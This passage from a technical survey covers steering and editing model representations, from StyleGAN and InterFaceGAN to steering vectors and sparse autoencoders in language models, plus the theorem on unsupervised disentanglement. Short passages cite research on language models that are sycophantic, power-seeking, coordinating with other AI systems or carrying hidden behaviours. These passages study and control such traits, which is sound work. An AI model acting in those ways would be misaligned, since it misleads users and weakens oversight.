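The same repair failed in part of StyleGAN, a later face generator with two latent codes. StyleGAN draws the first code, z, from a Gaussian distribution. A small network then turns z into a second code, w, which has no prescribed distribution, and the generator makes the picture from w. In the space of z codes, projection stopped the ageing edit from adding glasses, as it had in PGGAN. In the space of w codes, ageing a face also added glasses, but the age and glasses directions were already almost orthogonal, so subtracting the projection changed almost nothing. Shen and colleagues concluded that StyleGAN had learned an age direction that included eyeglasses even though it was orthogonal to the eyeglasses direction.

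The classifiers sorted faces more accurately in w than in z, so weak classifiers aren't an obvious explanation. Nearly all the directions in w were perpendicular to each other, although the attributes were correlated in the training photographs. Shen and colleagues suggest that w has a more complicated distribution than a Gaussian, so a flat boundary may be inaccurate and a non-linear classifier might solve the problem.

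They also measured side effects directly, by editing 2,000 generated faces and scoring them again. In PGGAN, moving along the age direction barely changed the glasses score, but moving along the glasses direction raised the age score a lot. The dot product of two directions is the same in either order, so it can't explain this difference on its own. The constants λ might explain part of it. If d is the dot product, a step of size α along the glasses direction should change the age score by λ(age) × α × d, and the same step along the age direction should change the glasses score by λ(glasses) × α × d. If the age score is generally more sensitive, it will therefore change more here too. But under these formulas both effects have the same sign, and both are zero when the directions are perpendicular. The StyleGAN results for glasses contradict the second prediction.

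### Writing an attribute and reading it

InterFaceGAN uses an attribute's reader as its *writer* too, meaning the direction that an editor adds to produce the attribute. Suppose that each reader gives the attribute's true score and that the scores are linear. Adding the writer w₁ at strength α then changes attribute 2 by

α r₂ᵀw₁,

where r₂ is the reader of attribute 2. The side effect is zero if the first writer is perpendicular to the second *reader*. Making the two writers perpendicular to each other is a different condition, and it guarantees nothing about the side effect.

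A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the readers be (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that attribute 1 is the first coordinate and attribute 2 is the second. Let the writers be (1, 0.5) and (−0.3, 1). The first writer raises attribute 2 by 0.5 and the second lowers attribute 1 by 0.3, so the two cross-effects have opposite signs.

To orthogonalise the first writer against the second, an editor divides their dot product, 1 × (−0.3) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.2, by the squared length of the second writer, 1.09, and subtracts that multiple of the second writer:

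(1, 0.5) − 0.183 × (−0.3, 1) ≈ (1.06, 0.32).

The writers are now perpendicular, but 0.32 of the unwanted 0.5 remains. Projecting out the second reader instead gives

(1, 0.5) − 0.5 × (0, 1) = (1, 0),

which removes the side effect completely.

| Direction added | Change in attribute 1 | Change in attribute 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First writer | 1 | 0.5 |
| First writer, made perpendicular to the second writer | 1.06 | 0.32 |
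| First writer, made perpendicular to the second reader | 1 | 0 |

The original writers have a cosine similarity of only 0.17 because their cross-effects have opposite signs and partly cancel in the dot product. If the second writer were (−0.5, 1), the cross-effects would cancel exactly and the writers would already be orthogonal. Orthogonalising them would change nothing, and the first writer would still raise attribute 2 by 0.5. With more than two numbers, writers can be orthogonal even when their cross-effects have the same sign. For example, (1, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 1, −1) are orthogonal, but each raises the other's attribute by 0.5 if the readers give the third number zero weight.

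An editor who has no reader can measure the cross-effects instead. In the example, steering with each writer separately would show that the first raises attribute 2 by 0.5 and the second raises it by 1. Subtracting half of the second writer from the first therefore cancels the side effect and gives (1.15, 0). An editor relying on the angle between the writers would have subtracted only 0.18 of the second.

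In PGGAN, the same vector can serve as both reader and writer because the codes are uncorrelated. For Gaussian codes with covariance matrix Σ and a linear score with reader r, the difference of means between high-scoring and low-scoring codes points along Σr. PGGAN's designers chose a distribution in which Σ is the identity matrix, so Σr is r. When the numbers in a code are correlated, the reader and writer usually point in different directions. If two numbers have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the reader (1, 0) has the writer (1, 0.5), as in the example. If the second vector comes from another contrast set, in which the correlation is −0.3, the reader (0, 1) has the writer (−0.3, 1). Language models aren't designed to have uncorrelated activations, so their differences of means will usually differ from their readers.

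In StyleGAN, the glasses direction in w was a classifier's vector, so the age direction was already nearly perpendicular to that vector, yet editing age still added glasses. A classifier that sorts unedited codes correctly may therefore fail to predict what an edit will do. For example, two numbers in w might nearly always rise and fall together, with the generator drawing glasses based on the first and the classifier relying on the second. The classifier would then sort ordinary codes almost perfectly, but an age direction that raised only the first number would add glasses without changing the classifier's score. Shen and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, an editor needs either a classifier fitted to the results of edits or direct measurements of how each edit affects other attributes.

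Projecting out the reader also relies on linearity, meaning that a step must change attribute 2 by the same amount from every starting point and in proportion to its strength. Suppose attribute 2 is the second number plus a tenth of the square of the first. Starting from zero, the apparently clean direction (1, 0) then raises attribute 2 by 0.1 at strength 1 and by 0.9 at strength 3. In a language model, the projection keeps the reader's score constant only at the layer being steered, and later layers may still produce the behaviour from what remains. The hidden behaviours that Hahm and colleagues studied survived a similar projection, but that projection removed a writer, so we don't know whether removing a reader would have worked.

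In language models too, vectors that detect a trait well can steer it unreliably. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) computed vectors for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The vectors were useful for detecting personality, but how well they steered it depended strongly on the context. Explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently overrode the vectors.

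### Personality vectors that overlap

The Big Five personality traits are a good test of orthogonalising because they overlap. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) took the difference in mean activations between 5,000 texts that express a trait strongly and 5,000 that express it weakly. They did this for each trait and combined the results from several layers into one vector per trait. The vectors for openness and extraversion had a cosine similarity of 0.68, and those for agreeableness and neuroticism had one of −0.55. Conscientiousness and extraversion were almost orthogonal, at 0.04.

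Bhandari and colleagues found that making all five vectors perpendicular reduced the dependence between them but also caused what they call a substantial drop in steering power, though they give no figures. They also mention a significant drop after orthogonalising agreeableness and openness, whose similarity was only 0.37. In the end they orthogonalised only pairs with a similarity above 0.5.

The loss of length alone probably doesn't explain this, because removing the extraversion component from the openness vector leaves 73% of its length, and a higher strength could compensate. Bhandari and colleagues think that some pairs of traits share meaning that a model needs to express either one coherently, and that removing the shared part pushes the activations out of their natural range. The subtracted part may also have been raising the target trait. The number of dimensions may be another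 constraint. Three dimensions account for 96% of the variation among the five vectors in the Llama model, and at most three directions can be mutually perpendicular in three dimensions.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *PERSONA*. They used instructions that encourage or suppress each Big Five trait to compute separate vectors for its high and low ends, and found that the traits were roughly orthogonal without correction. The exceptions often made sense. For example, the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" overlapped, perhaps because texts about anxious people also describe them as inattentive. Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors together raised both extraversion and agreeableness on a personality questionnaire adapted for language models.

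Feng and colleagues also tested whether changing one trait disturbs another. They held the "outgoing" vector at strength 1, varied the "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2, and had a language model score the answers from 0 to 100. At the best layer, agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. Across five layers, extraversion never moved more than 1.2 points from its score without the compassionate vector. It rose at every layer as they strengthened that vector, by about a ninth as much as agreeableness, but they regard this rise as statistically insignificant.

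This is good evidence that two traits can be steered almost independently. But it covers only one pair, extraversion and agreeableness, and probably an easy one, because their similarity was only 0.25 in the Llama model that Bhandari and colleagues studied. Openness and extraversion would have been a harder test.

### Fitting each vector after the last

Interference matters most when someone wants several traits at once. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that orthogonalising finished vectors doesn't address. If one vector acts at layer 10 and another at layer 15, the first changes the activations that reach layer 15. The second vector was computed from unsteered activations, so it may no longer point towards its trait.

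Their solution is to compute the vectors one after another. They train a classifier for the first trait on unsteered activations and use its weights as the steering vector. They then train the second classifier on a mixture of unsteered activations and activations shifted by random amounts along the first vector. The mixture for the third classifier includes shifts along both earlier vectors, and so on. Since shifts along the first vector don't help predict the second trait, the second classifier learns to ignore them, which tends to make its weights perpendicular to the first vector.

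Hoppe and colleagues describe this as orthogonalising the vectors, but it differs from Shen's projection because the second classifier is trained on the first vector's effect after the intervening layers have processed it. The training can therefore account for changes that the angle between two finished vectors would miss. It makes the second vector robust to the first, but doesn't adjust the first to the second. The method also uses each classifier to steer, so if the second classifier's output doesn't change under the first vector's shift, that doesn't prove the second trait stays the same.

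In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method came close to a profile of high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism, with little change in the other two traits. Steering with independently trained vectors made the text incoherent before the traits had moved much. The sequential vectors also produced higher trait scores at any given perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is. But the answers were at most 20 tokens long, so the test provides little evidence about longer conversations.

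### Orthogonal vectors and remaining interference

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tested orthogonalising most directly. One of their examples is a therapy chatbot that should be warm without being sycophantic, meaning that it shouldn't simply agree with whatever a patient says. They used a seven-billion-parameter Llama model and questions with two possible answers, and counted how often the model preferred the sycophantic or the warm one:

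| Steering | Prefers the sycophantic answer | Prefers the warm answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, original vectors | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, orthogonalised vectors | 51.5% | 42.0% |

Combined steering reduced warmth by 31.5 points. Orthogonalising recovered 12 of those points without making the model more sycophantic, but the model was still much less warm than with no steering, even though one of the two vectors was meant to make it warmer. The loss comes from the sycophancy vector, which cuts warmth by 35 points when applied alone. The warmth vector hardly affects sycophancy. Orthogonalising removes the sycophancy component from the warmth vector but doesn't change the sycophancy vector, which therefore still reduces warmth.

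The contrast sets may be partly responsible. Ogasawara and colleagues wrote the warm and cold answers to differ in tone but not in substance, but they believe some examples express both warmth and sycophancy, and few landed in the region of activations for warmth without sycophancy.

Their full method also changes how steering works. Instead of pushing every activation by the same amount, it *sets* the activation to a chosen level along the steering vector, so an activation that is already at that level doesn't move. With two overlapping vectors, setting the second level disturbs the first, and the result depends on the order. To avoid this, they write each activation x as

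x = r + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the steering vectors and r is the part of the activation perpendicular to both. They then set z₁ and z₂ separately. Changing one leaves the other as it was, and they prove that the order no longer matters.

However, the proof is about these coordinates, not the model's behaviour. In effect, the method builds a reader for each vector from the geometry of the vectors. With the writers (1, 0.5) and (−0.3, 1) from the earlier example, its reader for attribute 2 would be about (−0.43, 0.87). This reader gives zero for the first writer, even though the first writer raises attribute 2 by 0.5.

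Ogasawara and colleagues tested pairs of traits such as seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems, whose vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.87. They measured how much one trait's score varied when they changed the strength of the other, so a lower number means less interference. Averaged over the ten combinations with the most similar vectors, the results were:

| Method | Variation in the measured trait |
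|---|---|
| Adding both vectors | 1.51 |
| Setting levels, measured trait first | 0.98 |
| Setting levels, measured trait second | 0.36 |
| Setting levels with orthogonalised vectors, either order | 0.83 |

Much of the improvement came from setting levels instead of pushing. Averaged over the two orders, setting levels left less interference without orthogonalising (0.67) than with it (0.83). Orthogonalising does treat the two traits equally, whereas without it, controlling the second trait disturbs the first.

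These scores come from the model's preference between two given answers. Orthogonalising mattered much more when the model wrote freely and another language model rated the trait from 0 to 10. With the second trait held low, simple addition could move the first trait by 1.95 points on average, while setting levels moved it by only 0.09 without orthogonalising and 2.24 with it. With the second trait held high, the three figures were 2.79, 0.16 and 3.29. Setting levels therefore hardly worked in free text without orthogonalising, and with it beat simple addition by only 15% to 18%.

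Other results were mixed. In an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, this time measured on the two-answer questions, the orthogonalised method had a wider range than simple addition when the second trait was low (0.69 against 0.54) and a narrower one when it was high (0.38 against 0.62). In a newer Llama model steered for truthfulness, low toxicity and low bias, setting levels raised the share of truthful choices from 63% to 84%, but only to 78.5% with orthogonalising. Orthogonalising the vectors also slightly lowered the other two scores.

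How two traits combine may also depend on whether the model already shows them. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) steered two models towards 53 traits and distinguished traits that a model shows by default from traits that steering can bring out. In a Qwen model, steering raised the score for exaggerated language by about 42 points on average but slightly lowered the score for respectfulness, which the model already showed. The results for pairs of traits depended on which kind each trait was. If a trait is already near its maximum, its vector can't raise it much further, whatever the angle between the two vectors.

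## Are single coordinates or learned features cleaner to edit than averaged directions?

Moving a code along an averaged direction changes nearly every number in it. If a generator had a separate number for each attribute, an editor could change one attribute's number and leave the rest alone. Projection could not separate age from glasses in StyleGAN's w codes, but the same generator computes a third set of numbers from w, and many attributes have their own number in that set.

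### Three spaces in one generator

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) explains why StyleGAN has a second code, w. A generator must turn every likely Gaussian code z into a plausible picture. If the training photographs included no long-haired men, but separate numbers in z controlled masculinity and hair length, some codes would produce long-haired men, and the discriminator would learn to reject them. Training therefore bends the relation between codes and attributes until the missing combination disappears, which entangles masculinity with hair length. The network that computes w can undo much of this bending because w has no prescribed distribution.

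The codes z and w each have 512 numbers, and Z and W are the spaces of all such codes. StyleGAN starts drawing from a fixed block of learned numbers, not from w. It passes this block through a series of convolutions, each of which turns one stack of feature maps into another. A feature map, or *channel*, is a grid of numbers that records where in the picture some pattern occurs. At each convolution, a learned linear step converts w into *style parameters*, which adjust the channels.

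In StyleGAN2, which Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, each channel has one style parameter. Parameter sᵢ scales channel i by multiplying all the convolution weights applied to it:

new weightᵢⱼₖ = sᵢ × weightᵢⱼₖ,

where j is the output channel and k the position in the convolution's small window. The network then divides the weights for each output channel by their overall length, so that the output keeps roughly the same spread. Doubling one style parameter thus gives its channel more influence relative to the others without amplifying the whole signal.

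*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) calls the space of these parameters StyleSpace, or S. A generator of 1024 × 1024 faces has 9,088 of these parameters, 6,048 for feature maps and 3,040 for converting feature maps to colours. Changing one number in S scales a single channel, whereas changing one in w alters style parameters in every layer.

### Scoring the coordinates

To compare the three spaces, Wu and colleagues used scores from Eastwood and Williams (2018), *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. The method trains a model to predict each attribute from the code and records how important each coordinate is to each prediction. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of coordinate i's total importance that belongs to attribute j, and K the number of attributes. The *disentanglement* of coordinate i is

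Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ.

A coordinate's *disentanglement* score is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one attribute and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. With four attributes, a coordinate that matters equally for two scores 0.5. The overall score is an average weighted by each coordinate's importance. *Completeness* applies the same formula to each attribute, giving 1 if a single coordinate accounts for the attribute and 0 if all coordinates contribute equally. *Informativeness* is how well the latent code predicts the attributes, which Wu and colleagues measured by classification accuracy.

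They generated 500,000 faces, scored them with classifiers trained on CelebA's labels, and kept the 31 attributes that were neither very rare nor nearly universal. For each attribute, they used only the 2% of faces that scored highest and the 2% that scored lowest.

| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
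| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Under these formulas, a coordinate would score 0.31 if it mattered equally for about 11 of the 31 attributes, 0.54 for about five, and 0.75 for between two and three. The completeness scores correspond to an attribute spread evenly over about 140 coordinates in Z, 15 in W and three in S.

In a separate comparison on different pictures, W+, a space that gives each layer its own w code, scored 0.54 for disentanglement and S scored 0.63. Wu and colleagues say W+ scored lower because each of its coordinates still affects all the style parameters of a layer.

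All these scores come from unedited pictures, so they show how well the coordinates detect attributes. We would need to edit pictures to test whether changing a coordinate also changes the attribute.

### Finding a channel for an attribute

Wu and colleagues first looked for channels that affect only one part of the picture. For 1,000 faces, they calculated how strongly each pixel responds to a small change in each style parameter, and compared the most responsive area with a map of regions such as hair, mouth and clothes. A channel counted as locally active if one region was the best match in most of the faces and no other region was the best match more than half as often. Of the 6,048 feature-map channels, 1,871 passed. About 35% of these affected clothes and 21% hair. Some controls were very fine, with different ear channels changing the ear's visibility, its shape and whether it had an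 earring. Of the ten most localised channels for each region, they judged between four and ten to be meaningful.

To find the channel for a given attribute, they start from something close to a difference of means. They take the style parameters of a few example faces, subtract the average over all generated faces, and divide by each parameter's standard deviation. They then rank the channels by

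|average difference| / standard deviation of the differences across the examples.

Wu and colleagues rank a channel highly if it is far from its normal value in all the examples, then change only one channel to make an edit. An ordinary difference of means would add all the differences to the latent code, including every small correlated one.

StyleSpace Analysis used 1,000 examples for each of 26 attributes and inspected the 30 top-ranked channels. It found at least one clean control for 16 attributes, including smiling, glasses and grey hair, and the top-ranked channel was a correct one for 14 of the 16. Far fewer examples were often enough. In tests on sideburns, smiles and grey hair, 20 examples put a correct channel in the top five more than 92% of the time when the search covered only channels active in the relevant region. InterFaceGAN needs thousands of examples.

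The method found no clean channel for the other ten attributes. Most of them correlate with something else in the training photographs, as high cheekbones do with smiling. "Young" was one of the ten, but wrinkles, glasses and grey hair each had a channel. An editor can therefore add wrinkles and grey hair without adding glasses, which the age direction in W failed to do. However, the editor has to decide which visible changes make up ageing.

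### Directions found without labels

*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) looks for editing directions without using examples. It generates many random w codes and applies principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the codes vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary next most, and so on. A person then moves a slider for each direction, looks at what changes, and names the direction.

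The second direction for faces turned the head but also changed gender. Applying it only in the first three layers turned the head with fewer other changes. Restricting the layers didn't remove every side effect. Making a car look sportier still put it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth, perhaps because these features also appeared together in the training photographs.

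SeFa, from *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020), doesn't need to generate pictures. The first step of a generator typically computes Az + b, where z is the code and A is a matrix of learned weights. Adding αn to the code changes the result by αAn, whatever the starting code. SeFa finds the unit vectors n that make An longest, which are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues. The calculation takes less than a second. *OptGAN* (2022) shows that SeFa is approximately a principal component analysis of the weights, whereas GANSpace analyses the codes.

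Both searches therefore look for large changes, and a large change can involve several attributes. In PGGAN, the best SeFa direction for glasses raised the glasses score by 0.09 but changed the gender score by 0.55 and the age score by 0.46. InterFaceGAN's direction, which comes from labelled faces, changed the same three scores by 0.24, 0.37 and 0.19. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses alter too little of the picture to meet SeFa's objective. Each search produces directions that are perpendicular to one another by construction, but this evidently doesn't prevent side effects.

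### Measuring Attribute Dependency

A weak edit will usually have smaller side effects than a strong one, so a fair comparison has to hold the effect on the target constant. Wu and colleagues designed a measure called Attribute Dependency, or AD, to do this:

1. Choose faces that show the target attribute, such as grey hair, only slightly or not at all.
2. Edit each face, adjusting the strength until the target classifier's raw score has moved by a set amount, between a quarter and one standard deviation of that score.
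3. Record how much the raw score of every other attribute has changed, and divide each change by that attribute's own standard deviation.
4. Average over the other attributes and over the faces to get the mean AD. Taking the largest change in each face instead gives the maximum AD.

If an edit shifts three other attributes by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 standard deviations, its mean AD is 0.3 and its maximum AD is 0.6. The measure uses changes in raw scores because the classifiers are biased. For example, a lipstick classifier may classify a man wearing lipstick as not wearing it, but its score still changes when the lipstick gets stronger. Wu and colleagues also scored copies of faces that differed only in random details, such as the placement of hairs, to see how much of the result was noise.

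"StyleSpace Analysis" compared single channels with GANSpace and InterFaceGAN on 3,000 faces, using attribute dependency (AD) to measure how much an edit changes other attributes. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, the single channel had the lowest mean AD at every strength and also a lower maximum AD. Side effects were visible in the images too. InterFaceGAN's grey-hair edit added wrinkles, and GANSpace's lipstick edit lightened the face.

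This is direct evidence that single channels can be cleaner than directions that move the whole code. But all three attributes were among the 16 with a clean channel, so the comparison leaves out the ten hard cases. The measure also captures only changes that a classifier has been trained to detect.

To edit a real photograph, Wu and colleagues first had to find a code that reproduces it. Searching S directly gave a more accurate copy than searching W, but edits to the copy looked less natural. S has so many free parameters that the search can settle on combinations the generator never produces by itself. The researchers got better results by training an encoder to supply the starting point and searching only briefly from there.

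### A learned dictionary for language models

A language model's residual stream has no counterpart to S. Its individual numbers usually have no single meaning, and many researchers suspect that models store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The usual substitute is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a finished model's activations. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, give the standard form. An encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list f, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

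f = σ(hW_enc + b_enc), ĥ = fW_dec + b_dec,

where σ is a simple non-linear function, which in the basic design sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖f‖₁.

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding h. The second penalises the total size of the entries in f, which pushes most of them to zero for any given activation. Each entry is a *feature*. Its encoder weights detect it, and its row of the decoder matrix is the direction it contributes to the activation. To steer with a feature, a researcher uses its decoder direction as the steering vector.

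As with GANSpace, someone must then work out what each feature means. With thousands or millions of features, researchers have a language model label each one from the texts that activate it. The features are also not guaranteed to match the model's real concepts, since Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data cannot reveal the true factors without further assumptions.

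A feature's label can fail to predict the side effects of steering with it. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) examined 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. Increasing the steering strength of a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised a measure of gender bias by 10%, but also raised age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature about immigration itself changed them by only 3.9%. The abortion feature did not appear to be active in texts about immigration, so its label did not indicate this effect. Two features for neutrality and multiple perspectives had a broad effect that was desirable, reducing bias in all nine categories tested. The study did not compare features with averaged directions.

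### Features against averages

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *AXBENCH*, the benchmark that Xenos and colleagues later used. They took 500 concepts per task from the labels of SAE features in two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, the contrast set contained 72 responses that a language model wrote to include the concept and 72 ordinary responses. The researchers tested how well each method distinguished texts with the concept from texts without it, and how well it steered, using the 0-to-2 score for concept, instruction-following and fluency. For steering, they chose the best of 14 strengths on half of the test instructions and scored the other half.

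| Method | Detection (1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference of means beat the SAE features on both tests, but only modestly in steering, where it won on 59% of concepts with ties counted as half. Prompting was far ahead of both. The last two rows show that in language models, too, a method that detects concepts well can steer poorly. Picking the feature that best detected a concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse, and the linear classifier detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than either kind of feature.

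Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' result, because automatic labelling favours individual words over broader ideas. The steering score also doesn't measure whether other concepts changed, whereas Attribute Dependency would.

Combining many features can reverse the ranking. Liu and colleagues selected the features whose average values differed most between the two sides of a contrast set, and added them together in proportion to those values. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the success rate from 45.0% with difference of means to 59.7% for steering sentiment, and from 67.9% to 80.8% for removing toxicity. Fluency in the sentiment test fell from 4.37 to 3.98. In the smaller Gemma model, the gains were only three to four points, and difference of means remained slightly ahead on a third task, about conflicting knowledge.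 However, a sum of many features resembles a difference of means with the minor components filtered out, rather than a single coordinate.

### Why separate features can still have side effects

So many features are used because an SAE often splits one concept among several similar features. Mueller, Lee and colleagues measured this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), using the scores that Wu and colleagues had applied to StyleGAN. They generated sentences from a grammar that let them control voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of two small models. Disentanglement and informativeness were high, so most features responded to just one concept and together they captured all four. But completeness was low, and it usually took about ten features to capture a concept fully.

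Steering with a concept's top feature often changed several of the other three concepts, although judging by these scores it should have changed none of them. The effects of different features hardly interacted, which suggests that interference between features did not cause these changes. High disentanglement scores went together with clean edits in StyleGAN, but Mueller and colleagues show that they need not in language models, even with four simple concepts and artificial sentences.

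Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, found inconsistent effects on ordinary text too. Duan steered four models with 300 features each and recorded how each feature changed the next-token scores in different contexts. For groups of these features, Duan calculated the average cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, between the change in each context and the feature's mean change. It was 0.80 to 0.88 in Pythia-70M and 0.54 to 0.61 in GPT-2 small, but only about 0.2 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the two largest models, the same feature therefore had largely different effects across contexts. Steering also changed other features in later layers. Duan mostly used one fixed strength and did not test averaged directions, so these figures don't show that SAE features are worse than averaged directions.

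Steering learned features can also reduce a model's general ability. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying refusal features made a model better at resisting attempts to trick it into unsafe answers, but lowered its performance on several benchmarks, even for safe inputs.

SAE features may be more useful for measuring side effects than for steering. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) steer a model with a vector, then pass the text it writes back through the model and an SAE to see which features have become more active. They use these measurements to construct vectors that raise the intended feature with fewer side effects. On a range of tasks, their vectors balanced steering against coherence better than difference of means or single SAE features.

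### What StyleGAN's architecture contributed

StyleGAN was trained with its style parameters in place, and its designers encouraged them to act separately. Karras, Laine and Aila note that in the original version each style affects only one convolution before the next normalisation step replaces it. During training, they also generated many images from two codes, switching codes partway through the layers, so that the network could not rely on neighbouring layers having matching styles. BigGAN, another generator, can also take a different code at each layer but was not trained this way, and Härkönen and colleagues found its layer inputs more entangled than StyleGAN's.

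SAE features have neither advantage. Researchers train SAEs after the language model is trained, so the model never had to use the features as separate controls. The SAE training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but doesn't measure the effects of adding a feature's direction. That direction also goes into a running sum that all later layers use. The success of single channels in StyleSpace is therefore only an analogy for language models, and so far the measurements on SAE features mostly count against the analogy.

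In StyleGAN2, the share of channels that act locally depended on more than the architecture. Wu and colleagues found that 31% of feature-map channels were locally active in a generator trained on faces, but only 15% in one trained on cars and 8% in one trained on bedrooms, although all three had the same basic design.

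## What does the impossibility theorem for unsupervised disentanglement rule out?

GANSpace and sparse autoencoders both look for directions in unlabelled data. Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone can't show whether such a method has found the true attributes, however much data there is. The proof assumes that the method has no other information, so it doesn't cover steering vectors computed from labelled examples.

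### The theorem

Suppose every picture x comes from a list of independent *factors* z = (z₁, …, z_d), such as age and smile. An unsupervised method is given only the pictures and has to produce a *disentangled* representation, in which changing one factor changes only one coordinate.

The theorem says that if there are at least two factors and their joint density is the product p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d), then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the set of possible factor values onto itself, with two properties:

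∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every u,

P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for all u.

The first line means that every new coordinate depends on every old factor, so the two sets are completely entangled. The second means that the new coordinates have exactly the same distribution as the old factors.

Two different processes can produce the same images with the same probabilities. The first draws z and makes an image from it. The second draws ẑ from the same distribution, applies the inverse of f to get z, and makes the image from that. A representation that is disentangled for z is entangled for ẑ, and someone who has only the images can't tell which process made them.

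The simplest case is a rotation by 45 degrees. Let age z₁ and smile z₂ be independent standard Gaussian variables, and define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Each new variable has mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is half the variance of z₂ minus half the variance of z₁, which is zero, and for Gaussian variables like these that means they are independent. So u₁ and u₂ have the same joint distribution as age and smile. Solving for the old factors gives

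z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2.

Raising u₁ by one unit therefore raises both age and smile by 1/√2, or about 0.71. Raising u₂ by one unit lowers age by 0.71 and raises smile by 0.71. A generator that takes u as its code makes the same pictures as one that takes z, but neither number in u changes age without also changing the smile. The Gaussian code of a GAN has this symmetry, so its individual numbers need not correspond to individual attributes.

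A plain rotation would be noticeable with other distributions. Two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond. Locatello and colleagues avoid this by going through a Gaussian:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value that has this percentile in a standard Gaussian.
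3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, which mixes all the coordinates but leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged.
4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1.

There are infinitely many such matrices, and each gives a different f. Suppose the matrix is the 45-degree rotation and there are two uniformly distributed factors, both at 0.50. Raising the first new coordinate from 0.50 to 0.84 then moves both original factors to 0.76.

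In statistical terms, the factors are not *identifiable*, which means the data don't determine them uniquely, even if we ignore harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling them. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) use the same rotation to explain why an ordinary VAE has this problem, and show that replacing the Gaussian with another fixed distribution doesn't solve it.

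A method can still find the right axes despite the theorem. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, point out that its *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some solutions, may happen to favour z over f(z). But the bias has to suit the data, and we can't confirm that it does from the unlabelled pictures.

### What 12,600 trained models showed

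Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods have suitable biases. They trained six VAE variants on seven sets of simple images whose true factors they knew. Each variant had a different penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. They trained each variant on each image set at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength, for a total of 12,600 models. The seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting weights. They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement, including the one by Eastwood and Williams.

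The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. A lucky run with a poor penalty strength often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

This would matter less if researchers could pick out the good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues tried several quantities that need none, such as the reconstruction error and the training objective itself, but none of them consistently tracked disentanglement. They also tried choosing the settings that had scored best elsewhere, and compared the resulting model with one chosen at random:

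| Where the settings had scored best | How often they matched or beat a random choice |
|---|---|
| Same data set, same measure | 80.7% |
| Same data set, different measure | 62.6% |
| Different data set, same measure | 59.3% |
| Different data set, different measure | 54.9% |

The last two rows apply to someone with a new, unlabelled data set, and there the advantage over chance is small. Even with good settings, they can't tell which seed will work.

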